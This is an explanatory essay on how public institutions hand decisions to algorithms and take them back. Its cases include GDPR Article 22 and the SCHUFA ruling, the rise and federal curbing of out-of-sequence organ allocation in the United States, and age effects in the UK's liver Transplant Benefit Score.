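# When institutions hand decisions to algorithms and when they take them back

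## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

Public institutions make many decisions about individual people, such as which patient receives a donated liver, which child gets a place at a popular school, which benefit claims to investigate, and who waits for trial in jail rather than at home. Officials, doctors, teachers and judges used to make most of these decisions case by case. Since the mid-twentieth century, institutions have passed many of them to *algorithms*. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a decision, a ranking or a score. Someone may have written it by hand on a single page, or a computer may have derived it from thousands of past cases. A *handover* is an institution's choice to let an algorithm make, or largely determine, a decision that people used to make.

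Some handovers have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within days or ended only after years in court. Seven cases cover most of that range: the allocation of donated organs in the United States, the allocation of livers in the United Kingdom, school and university places in Chile and France, England's exam grades in 2020, the Australian debt-recovery scheme Robodebt, welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands, and risk scores for pretrial release in American courts. They were chosen because they are well documented, which skews the sample toward public scandals, since people tend to write at length about an administrative procedure when it has gone wrong. Little is written about an office that has used the same eligibility formula for thirty years without a complaint, or one that dropped a scoring tool after a disappointing trial and told nobody, so the share of failures among the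 seven does not show how often handovers fail.

In everyday speech, "algorithm" often means something close to artificial intelligence, but it can also cover much simpler calculations, and the difference matters in practice. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes an expert panel on automated decision systems that New York City convened in 2018. For its first several months, the panel could not agree on what it was studying, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. The broader sense is more useful for public decisions. Robodebt, for example, relied on averaging, which can be done by hand.

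### The parts of a handover

Suppose a charity's hostels have ten free beds and thirty applicants. Until now, a manager has read the applications and picked ten people. The charity wants to use an algorithm instead, and choosing the formula is only part of the work.

An algorithm that assigns ten beds to homeless people first needs a goal. The goal could be to house the people in most danger tonight, those who have waited longest, or those whom a bed would most help towards a permanent home, and each would lead to a different ten people being chosen. Santa Clara County in California faced this choice with its Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which predicts which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year, so that the county can house them first. Levy and colleagues call targeting cost an ethical decision, and possibly a defensible one, because high cost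 may go together with high need and the savings could pay for housing other people. But a young person who costs little now and may suffer for decades ranks lower, as do women, immigrants and members of minorities if they use fewer services for reasons unrelated to need. The tool's creators described it as fair and objective, but it can be so only after someone has chosen its goal.

Institutions often cannot measure what they care about, so they use data on something they can measure. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania wanted to forecast child abuse and neglect, but its screening tool predicted whether someone would report the family again and whether the child would end up in foster care. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours, caseworkers and judges do as well as on what parents do, and people in the community disproportionately reported Black and biracial families. The county also held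 far more records on families who use public services than on families who pay for private ones.

The third part is the rule that turns the data into an output. The remaining parts concern people. An *override* is an official's decision to depart from the output in a single case. For example, the manager might give a bed to the eleventh person on the list because she knows something that wasn't on the form. An *appeal* is a way for the applicant to have the output reviewed and changed. A system can have one without the other, and an appeal is little use if nobody can tell the applicant how the system reached her result.

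Finally, somebody must have the power to end the arrangement. For the hostel, that is the board of trustees. In government it may be a minister, a legislature or a court, and a contract can complicate matters because agencies buy many of these systems from private vendors. Levy and colleagues point out that in the United States purchasing is often exempt from the procedures that apply to policy decisions, such as keeping a record of the reasons. The choice of a goal can then bypass those procedures because it is treated as a technical detail of a purchase. Ending the arrangement also requires a *fallback*, meaning the people, skills and rules available to make the decision without the algorithm. If the manager has retired and nobody else has ever assessed an application, the trustees can switch off the algorithm but will have no way to choose among the thirty applicants.

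### Three kinds of algorithm

The simplest option for the hostel is a *priority rule*. Suppose an applicant gets three points for sleeping outside, two for a serious medical condition and one for each month of waiting, up to three. The ten applicants with the highest totals get beds, and ties go to whoever applied first. Ana sleeps outside and applied a month ago, so she has four points. Ben is on a friend's sofa, has a heart condition and has waited three months, so he has five. If the charity raises the weight for sleeping outside from three points to five, Ana has six points and passes Ben, although nothing about either of them has changed.

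A rule of this kind carries out a policy preference directly. It can contain an arithmetical mistake, but there is no independently correct list of ten names to check it against. Institutions still blame such rules. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff there pointed to a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". Levy and colleagues note that it had worked, in the sense that it faithfully applied the rules decision-makers had set.

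A *matching procedure* is useful when the places differ and applicants care which one they get. Suppose the ten beds are spread over three hostels. Each applicant lists the hostels in order of preference, and each hostel has its own priority order; the one beside the hospital puts people with medical conditions first. One common procedure runs in rounds:

1. Every applicant applies to the first hostel on their list.
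2. Each hostel provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of beds, and rejects the rest.
3. Everyone who has just been turned away applies to the next hostel on their list. Each hostel compares the newcomers with the people it is already holding, again keeps the highest-ranked and releases the others.
4. The rounds stop when nobody without a bed has a hostel left to try, and the provisional places become final.

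Ana might hold a bed at the hostel beside the hospital after the first round and lose it in the second, when Ben, rejected elsewhere, applies there and outranks her. She then tries her next choice. At the end, if an applicant has missed out on a hostel they preferred, everyone who got a bed there had higher priority. Twenty people still have no bed, because the procedure only allocates the beds that exist. The priority orders it uses are policy choices, just as the points were.

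The third kind is a *risk score*, a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as claim a benefit wrongly or miss a court date. A computer sets the weights instead of a person. The charity might take its records on 2,000 past applicants, note who was sleeping outside six months later, and have the computer find the combination of facts on the form that best predicts that outcome. The formula gives Ana a probability of 62 percent and Ben 35 percent, and beds go to the ten applicants with the highest probabilities.

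Unlike a points rule, a risk score is a prediction that can turn out to be false. A *false positive* is a person whom the score flags but who does not do the thing predicted; the opposite error is to miss someone who does. An agency that uses a score to pick people for investigation has to choose a cut-off, and lowering it catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. Scores are hard to check because once the hostel has given Ana a bed, nobody can observe whether she would have been sleeping outside without one. The old records have the same flaw. If the manager always housed the sickest applicants, few of them were sleeping outside six months later, so a score based on those records may rate sick people as low risk.

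### When advice decides

Any of these outputs can be binding or advisory. A *binding* output takes effect unless someone makes a formal exception. An *advisory* output informs an official who decides. Many arrangements lie between the two. The manager may have to give written reasons for departing from the list, get a colleague's signature, or make a provisional choice before seeing the score.

The label does not reliably describe what happens. Suppose a manager has thirty files, an hour to read them, and a score at the top of each. She can follow the score in no time, but departing from it takes an argument, and if the person she moved up the list causes trouble, the choice was hers alone. She may also have no idea what went into the score, which makes it hard to say when it is wrong. She could therefore follow it without trusting it very much. But a manager who follows the list 95 times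 in 100 may also agree with it. To tell agreement from deference, one would have to know what she chose before the score existed, or what she does when it is plainly mistaken.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely"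 on automated processing, an institution can avoid it by putting an official at the end of the process and calling the algorithm's output advice.

The leading case on that way out is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks scores estimating whether a consumer will repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

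The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that when a score plays "a determining role" in this way, producing it is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The prohibition applies without the person affected having to invoke it. The judges also reasoned that if the score were treated as mere preparation, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic because it would not be making the decision, and the bank could not explain the logic because it generally does not know it.

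The test is therefore how people use a score, whatever the contract calls it. This makes the ruling powerful but also somewhat fragile. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. "Almost all" sets no exact percentage, and a lender that departs from the score in a fair number of cases might fall outside it. The Court was also dealing with two separate companies, so extending its reasoning to a caseworker who nearly always follows a score from her own agency's computer is plausible but a further step.

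Article 22 still has its original wording at the end of 2026, though the EU is revising it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), which speaks for Austria's Chamber of Labour, read it the same way. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise among national governments that keeps the prohibition and clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Barczentewicz (2026), who criticizes the Council's approach in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, found that the May draft also preserved the SCHUFA reading, with the clarification only in the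 non-binding preamble. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does.

The EU's separate AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many uses in education, welfare and the courts. According to Barczentewicz, amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

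The United Kingdom, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British Article 22 with provisions that generally permit solely automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A prohibition similar to the old one remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Much of the Act took effect on 5 February 2026.

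### Taking a decision back

A *reversal* is an institution's decision to stop using an algorithm or to return the decision to people. The algorithm need not have failed at its task. In 2017 Boston's public schools offered a $15,000 prize for an algorithm to redraw bus routes and school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won with one that met the district's goals, including fairer start times for minority and poorer families. Parents were furious at the disruption, and the district partly abandoned the project. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman, whose account Levy and colleagues summarise, blames the consultation, in which the district asked families what they wanted in the abstract but gave them almost no chance to examine or adjust the model's trade-offs.

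A court can also force an institution to stop using an algorithm. In a *court ban*, the court may forbid a particular system or strike down the legal basis for it. A ban usually comes late, because someone first has to suffer harm, find out what caused it and pay for a lawsuit.

Most changes are less drastic. *Repair* means changing the inputs, the weights or the goal while still letting the algorithm decide, as when the charity raised the points for sleeping outside. An institution can also make a binding output advisory. This formally returns the decision to a person, but it may change little in practice, as with the hurried manager who sees the score at the top of each file, particularly if nobody gives her more time or a better explanation of the score.

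Staff can also take a decision back without permission. In a *quiet bypass*, they routinely work around the algorithm's output while the rules still put it in charge. A single override with a reason on file is part of the system and does not count as a bypass. The habit can grow out of good motives. For example, a manager may skip the top three names because she has learned that they never turn up and she does not want to leave a bed empty. Since no one announces a bypass, outsiders can detect it only by comparing the ranking with what happened. If the last bed keeps going to someone ranked seventeenth, the applicant ranked tenth has no way of knowing that the published rule no longer describes how the charity allocates its beds.

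## Organ allocation in the United States: a ranking that staff began to skip

In the United States, a national computer system ranks patients for every organ from a deceased donor. For decades, the people who distribute the organs nearly always followed the ranking. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of cases in which they skipped patients rose from about 1 percent to almost 20 percent, although the rules still required them to go in order.

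### Why the country adopted a national list

Case-by-case selection of kidney patients had worked badly before. In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle could offer dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, to only a few of the people who needed it. An anonymous committee of local citizens chose among them, considering such things as income, occupation and number of dependants. David Robinson, a researcher on technology policy, recounts the episode in *Voices in the Code* (2022), his history of the American kidney algorithm. In 1972 Congress ended most rationing of dialysis by paying for nearly everyone's treatment, but funding could not increase the supply of kidneys for transplant.

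By the early 1980s, better drugs against rejection had made transplants more successful, and demand grew. Some families appealed for organs on television, and a Virginia doctor proposed a business that would broker kidneys from paid donors. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 banned the sale of organs. It also required a national list of people who need organs and a national system to match them with donors, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Act created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a public-private partnership that writes the allocation rules. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal health agency, oversees the network. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, ran it under contract from 1986.

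Published rules meant that a patient's place on the waiting list would not depend on money or publicity. Using an algorithm was also practical, because organs deteriorate within hours and no committee could compare thousands of candidates overnight.

### How a match run works

Staff at an *organ procurement organisation* handle each donation. There are 55 of these nonprofits, each with its own territory. They enter the donor's details into the national system, which produces a *match run*, an ordered list for that one organ. For a kidney, the steps are roughly these:

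1. The system removes patients who could not use the kidney, for example because of their blood type.
2. It places the kidney in one of four quality bands, using a score called the Kidney Donor Profile Index. The index is a percentile in which lower is better, so a kidney at 20 percent should outlast about four-fifths of the others.
3. It sorts the patients into classes, in an order that depends on the band. Patients near the donor's hospital generally come before those farther away, and the best kidneys go first to patients with the longest expected survival, with some exceptions.
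4. Within each class, it ranks patients by points. A year of waiting earns one point. Patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys get extra points because they can accept so few.

A patient who has waited four years and whose antibodies rule out 98 percent of donors gets 4 points for waiting and 24.4 for the antibodies. The patient therefore ranks ahead of someone in the same class who has waited twenty years and has no such antibodies. Like the hostel's points, these weights reflect a policy about who should come first.

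Staff then offer the kidney to the hospital of the first patient on the list. According to GAO, the hospital generally has an hour to respond, and the next hospital has 30 minutes. Procurement staff must follow the list, but surgeons may refuse any offer on a patient's behalf, and often do.

Surgeons' refusals matter a great deal to patients. Neergaard (2026), in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine*, reported that how quickly patients receive a kidney varies roughly 16-fold between centres. The woman in the headline, Katherine Screws, moved to a hospital across the country and had her intestine transplant within weeks. About one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time.

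### The making of the 2014 kidney rules

The current kidney rules took about ten years to agree on, and Robinson's book is largely about that process. The older rules gave the most weight to waiting time. Some long-lasting kidneys went to people who died while the kidney still worked, and some young patients had to rejoin the list because the kidneys they received soon failed. In 2004 the network's kidney committee began to look for better rules.

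In 2007, the committee presented its first major proposal, Life Years From Transplant, at a public forum in Dallas. The formula estimated how long each patient would live with and without a transplant, and gave priority to those with the largest difference. The committee relied on simulations that applied different rules to the records of real donors and patients. These projected that the formula would produce a large gain in total years of life, but would also shift many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and doctors objected to the shift, and some doubted that a formula so hard to follow could predict an individual's survival well enough to decide who got a kidney. The committee dropped the proposal, though the United Kingdom later adopted a prediction of benefit for livers.

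In 2011 the committee suggested giving the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, and allocating the rest mainly to patients within fifteen years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials objected that age matching would conflict with the law against age discrimination, so the committee dropped that part and kept the rule for the best fifth. The final version also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients registered years later. This helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them, among whom Black patients were overrepresented. The network's board approved the rules in 2013, and they took effect in December 2014.

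Public comment led the committee to give up much of the projected gain in life-years for rules that more people could accept. But professionals participated more than patients, and the method depended on simulation software and a national registry of outcomes that few public agencies have. Robinson also warns that debate over a formula can draw attention away from the decisions around it, such as which patients doctors refer for a transplant.

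### Taking race out of the inputs

Since 2022 the network has made two changes to remove race from the calculations behind the ranking. The first concerned waiting time, which a patient can start to accrue before dialysis, once estimated kidney function falls to a set level. Doctors calculate the estimate from a blood test, and the formulas in common use gave Black patients a higher figure than other patients with the same test result. Black patients therefore qualified later than other patients whose kidneys were equally bad.

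The network banned these formulas in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that candidates had lost. By June 2025 more than 21,000 candidates had regained time, a median of 1.7 years, according to Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), which summarises a study of about 181,000 adults. The study associated the policy with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, an increase Epocrates describes as short-term. The effect is modest for such a large correction, but 1.7 years adds only 1.7 points, and a higher place on the list still leads only to an offer, which a surgeon may refuse.

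The second repair removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the quality index. The index had treated a kidney from a Black donor as more likely to fail than an otherwise identical kidney from someone else. The network put the new version into use on 31 October 2024 and has been monitoring it (OPTN, 2025).

*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year before the rescoring with the year after. The number of kidneys from Black donors in the best band, 0 to 20 percent, rose by 144 percent. Hospitals used 71.5 percent of the kidneys recovered from Black donors, up from 66.9 percent, while use of other donors' kidneys rose less, from 70.1 to 72.1 percent. Within most bands, however, the share of Black donors' kidneys that hospitals used fell. The overall gain seems to have come from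 moving kidneys into bands where hospitals accept more of them, rather than from surgeons becoming more willing to accept a kidney with a given score.

### How staff came to leave the list

Skipping the list is officially called *allocation out of sequence* (AOOS). Wilkerson (2025), chair of the official group on the problem, put the rate at about 1 percent in 2019 and about 18 percent in 2024 in a letter titled *AOOS Workgroup Update*. Procurement staff usually skip the list by making an *open offer*, in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients.

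The New York Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants for an investigation that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). The article opens with Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had spent nearly a decade on the waiting list and whose antibodies ruled out almost every kidney. In spring 2024 he ranked first for a kidney that was an excellent match. After another hospital cancelled an operation that had a prior claim on the kidney, the Texas organisation LifeGift gave that hospital an open offer. The hospital's surgeons transplanted the kidney into a man 3,557 places below Marcus. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours, and kidneys can last up to 48 hours on a pump. LifeGift said it had acted in good faith to place the organ.

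In 2020, shortly before the rise, federal regulators moved to grade procurement organisations and, from 2026, to remove the worst performers. In Glasgow (2025), *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs*, the transplant researcher Jesse Schold explains that the grades depend on how many organs an organisation recovers and how many are transplanted. Staff responded by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors. But hospitals are judged on how many of their patients survive the first year after a transplant, so the procurement organisations had to find takers for organs that hospitals had good reason to refuse.

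Then, in March 2021, the network began offering kidneys first within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, a wider area than before. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* compares three periods between 2008 and 2022. Out-of-sequence or expedited placement accounted for 0.5 percent of transplants before the 2014 rules, 1.5 percent under them and 13 percent after the 2021 change. Kidneys' time in cold storage rose from 17 hours to 19.6. Heads of procurement organisations told the Times that the wider area left them short of time, although UNOS had found no dramatic change in how far organs travelled. The two reforms came too close together for these figures to separate their effects.

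Procurement organisations then developed their own practices around the shortcut. In St. Louis, Mid-America Transplant required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, and later cut the limit to eight hours and then six. Former employees in South Carolina described a spreadsheet of preferred doctors to call when staff were too busy to work through the list. The organisation there said it used the spreadsheet only for organs at risk of going to waste. In Ohio, employees of Lifebanc said they had orders to steer organs to the Cleveland Clinic. Lifebanc said that every procurement organisation makes offers to centres likely to accept. A faster search also saves the procurement organisation money, because the hospital pays a set fee for each organ however long the search takes.

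The network's oversight committee took no action in more than 99.5 percent of the skipping cases it reviewed, according to records that the Times obtained. Some employees said they made open offers by phone and logged them only if the hospital took the organ, or always gave "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when it was false. Patients had no practical way to appeal, because nobody told them they had been skipped.

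### Who gained

Kidneys give researchers an unusually good comparison because most donors provide two. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, a study that Yu led and discusses in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), covers 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors. In about half the cases, staff placed one kidney by the list and the other outside it. If the donor's age or illness had forced staff to hurry, both kidneys would probably have been hard to place.

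Out-of-sequence kidney transplants reached 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Among the split pairs, the median position at which staff left the list fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. Yu and colleagues conclude that staff were leaving the list well before they could know that a kidney was hard to place. The median number of hospitals that had received an offer by then fell much less, from 14 to 10, so staff may still have tried a fair number of hospitals before leaving the list.

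Out-of-sequence recipients were more likely to be older, male, white or Asian, and highly educated than the people who received the other kidney from the same donor. They were also more likely to have private insurance (29.1 percent versus 23.0 percent) and to have not yet started dialysis (17.1 percent versus 10.2 percent). Their kidneys travelled farther, a median of 171 nautical miles versus 99, even though out-of-sequence allocation is meant to save time. The researchers found no significant difference in patient or kidney survival between the two groups.

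Paired kidneys can still differ, since one may have a cyst or a damaged artery that the other lacks. But the reasons staff recorded for these kidneys did not mostly concern the organ or the donor.

The evidence on race is less consistent. Schold and colleagues, who studied kidney transplants from 2020 to 2023, found that out-of-sequence recipients were less often white and tended to receive lower-quality kidneys. They looked at the practice as a whole, while Yu and colleagues could compare two kidneys from the same donor. Both studies found that patients who were older, male, privately insured or had not been on dialysis benefited from it.

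A few hospitals gained much more than the rest when staff skipped the list. ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access* reports that 11 centres accounted for more than half of the gains in an analysis of 3,644 liver donors from 2022 to 2024. The rate of skipping ranged from 3.5 to 40.2 percent across procurement organisations. For hearts, the Times found that about 80 percent normally went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but fewer than 40 percent did when staff skipped the list. Healthier recipients improve a hospital's survival figures. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came in.

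### Whether skipping saved organs

Procurement organisations defend skipping by arguing that it is better to give an organ to a patient far down the list than to no one. Dorrie Dils, president of their association, AOPO, told the Times that skipping "speaks to the desperation of making sure that organ gets transplanted". AOPO points out that its members do not control whether hospitals accept organs, and that hospitals turned down 11,342 recovered organs in one year. Some transplant doctors share this view. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, a study from one transplant centre, describes the practice as a faster route for kidneys that were not placed in time through the ordinary list.

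The proportion of kidneys that went unused rose by 6.8 percent between 2020 and 2023, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). If skipping had saved many organs, one would hope to see less waste as it spread. HRSA's *Staying Compliant*, a guidance page for procurement organisations, adds that organisations that skip at higher rates also tend to waste more organs. Neither fact settles whether skipping saves organs. Organisations that recover more organs from old and sick donors will probably skip more often and also lose more organs, whether or not skipping helps. Staff who logged only their successful open offers also left out much of the evidence that could have settled the question.

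The decline in skipping since then gives a somewhat better test. If skipping had been rescuing large numbers of kidneys, waste should have risen when staff cut back. Instead, the kidney discard rate fell in 2025, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026). Deceased-donor donations also fell that year, so hospitals may have had fewer poor-quality kidneys to refuse, and the change to the quality index may also have helped. Skipping may still have saved some individual organs, but the figures give little support to the claim that a rate near 20 percent was necessary. The Times also found that 37 percent of the kidneys that staff placed outside the normal process in 2024 had above-average quality scores.

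### The federal response

The network at first defended the practice, arguing in a September 2024 reply to HRSA that federal rules allow for skipping as a failsafe against wasting organs (OPTN, 2024). The health department's lawyers read the same provision more narrowly. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* now explains that the provision lets a transplant hospital choose another patient if an organ would otherwise go to waste, but gives procurement organisations no such power. On the department's reading, procurement staff lacked the kind of authority that judges have to depart from a pretrial risk score.

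In February 2025 HRSA ordered the network to tighten its oversight and produce a plan to correct the problem. A public dashboard followed on 27 August, and HRSA prepared a compliance report on each of the 55 procurement organisations. In its guidance, HRSA tells them to follow the match run unless they have an approved exception for fast placement, and says none currently exists. HRSA also dropped the monthly case reviews, which it said in *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* had not led to meaningful action.

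Skipping became less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gave a rate of 15.2 percent for June 2025. A blog post, *Good news for the weekend?*, quotes a January 2026 Times report that put the rate at about 9 percent in recent months. The estimates below cover different organs and periods, so they show the direction of the change better than its exact size.

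| Period | Out of sequence | Organs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1% | all | Wilkerson |
| 2020 | 2% | kidneys | Hooper Lundy |
| 2023 | 16% | kidneys | Hooper Lundy |
| 2024 | about 18% | all | Wilkerson |
| 2024 | 22.6% | kidneys | Yu |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 16.8% | kidneys | He and colleagues |
| June 2025 | 15.2% | all | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Months before January 2026 | about 9% | all | *Good news for the weekend?* |

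The network's board heard in April 2026 that skipping had fallen since 2025 and that closer oversight seemed to be the reason, but the minutes in OPTN (2026) give no rate for 2026. The 9 percent figure is about half the 2024 level but still several times the 2019 level. The public can follow the totals on the dashboard but can't see how the compliance committee deals with offenders. According to HRSA (2026), the committee has met in closed session since November 2025 and publishes no summaries.

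If the rules are only enforced more strictly, staff still have no lawful way to place a kidney faster when it is about to spoil. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, has a rule for such cases. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) explains that once five centres have refused a kidney because of its quality, staff may phone several nearby centres at the same time. Each centre can propose two patients, and the kidney goes to the proposed patient who ranked highest on the original list. The American workgroup has discussed a similar idea. Under the draft OPTN (2026) recorded in January, several hospitals could consider a hard-to-place kidney at once, but the match run would still determine who received it.

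The network is also revising its lung rules because skipping increased after it introduced a new lung scoring system in 2023. HRSA (2026) says the revision aims to speed up placement and improve compliance, which would give staff less reason to depart from the ranking.

As of April 2026, the fast route for kidneys was still a proposal. Procurement staff are also still under pressure. In October a Florida judge let the federal rule for removing poorly performing organisations proceed, and Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that it could bring further turmoil.

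## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: a prediction of benefit under review

After patients and doctors objected, the American kidney committee dropped a ranking based on predicted years of life gained. The United Kingdom adopted that kind of ranking for livers in March 2018. A computer predicts how long each patient on the national waiting list would live with and without a particular donated liver, and the patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, but young adults waited much longer than older ones. A review in 2025 recommended a different score.

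### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, most livers went first to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died. Doctors there chose the recipient, usually by need, so a patient's chances depended partly on which of the seven centres was treating them.

In November 2013 a working group began to compare alternatives. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the public body that runs organ allocation, the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals that the health service considered. Allocation by *need* gives the liver to the sickest patient, allocation by *utility* to the one who would live longest after the transplant, and allocation by *benefit* to the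 one whose life the transplant would extend the most. Each can pick a different person, as in this invented case:

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with this liver | Gain | Chosen under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 3 months | 4 years | 3.75 years | need |
| Tom | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | benefit |
| Joan | 8 years | 14 years | 6 years | utility |

Allocating by need prevents the most immediate deaths, but some livers go to people who will not live long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most use out of each liver but leaves the sickest to die. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two, but benefit is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on two predictions.

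In November 2014, the working group recommended offering livers by predicted benefit. The evidence came from a simulation that Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Using the national transplant registry, statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then took a separate group of patients, whose data they had not used to build either model, and simulated who would have received each liver under the first model alone, the second alone, and the difference between them, which is the benefit. Benefit gave the best results, judged by deaths on the list and years of life.

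### How the score ranks patients

The national scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury while a ventilator kept their blood circulating. For an adult donor, the main steps are these:

1. The most urgent groups come first, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed, some children, and patients who need several organs.
2. If none of them takes the liver, the computer picks one of two lists at random. Nine times in ten it picks the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it picks a list of patients with less common problems, such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.
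3. On the main list, it leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms and takes account of blood group.
4. For each remaining patient, it predicts survival over the next five years with this liver and without a transplant. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, and six about the donor.
5. It subtracts the second prediction from the first. The result is the patient's *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

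The predictions are averages. Let T(t) be the probability that a patient is alive on day t with this liver, and W(t) the probability without a transplant. Five years contain about 1,826 days, so

score = [T(1) + T(2) + … + T(1826)] − [W(1) + W(2) + … + W(1826)].

Each bracket is the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years, so neither can exceed 1,826. The score changes from one liver to the next because T depends on the donor.

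The output is unusually binding. The patient's hospital can accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer, even if the surgeon thinks another of her patients needs it more. The hospital has 45 minutes to answer, and if it declines, the offer moves down the list.

Doctors still choose the recipient when a liver comes from a donor who died because the heart stopped. The liver goes to a nearby centre, which can give it to anyone on its list. These livers are roughly twice as likely to fail. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Patients on the main benefit list received 2,389 livers through named offers. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a charity's response to the 2025 review, calls the centres' discretion a lifeline for some patients who would wait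 a long time under the score. American procurement staff had no comparable legal discretion when they began to skip patients on their list.

The centres had stayed in practice at choosing recipients, so they also provided a fallback. During the first wave of Covid-19, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant let centres give a liver offered for a named patient to any of their patients. It then reinstated the ranking.

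### Why younger patients score lower

Researchers in Edinburgh tested the effect of age with the records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom the city's transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill, with a median of 56 on UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity. American and European scales showed no difference either. The predictions, however, were far apart:

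| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The median scores were 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. They differ slightly from the bottom row because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. By either measure, the older group's predicted benefit is almost double the younger group's.

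Only 26 days of the gap come from the predictions with a transplant, while 598 come from the predictions without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 percent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the predictions with a transplant are similar for nearly everyone. The score therefore mostly measures need, even though the main argument for it was that it would also account for how well patients do after the operation.

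The Edinburgh researchers found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even with disease too mild for the waiting list, which requires a UKELD of at least 49. Many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60 to expect an offer.

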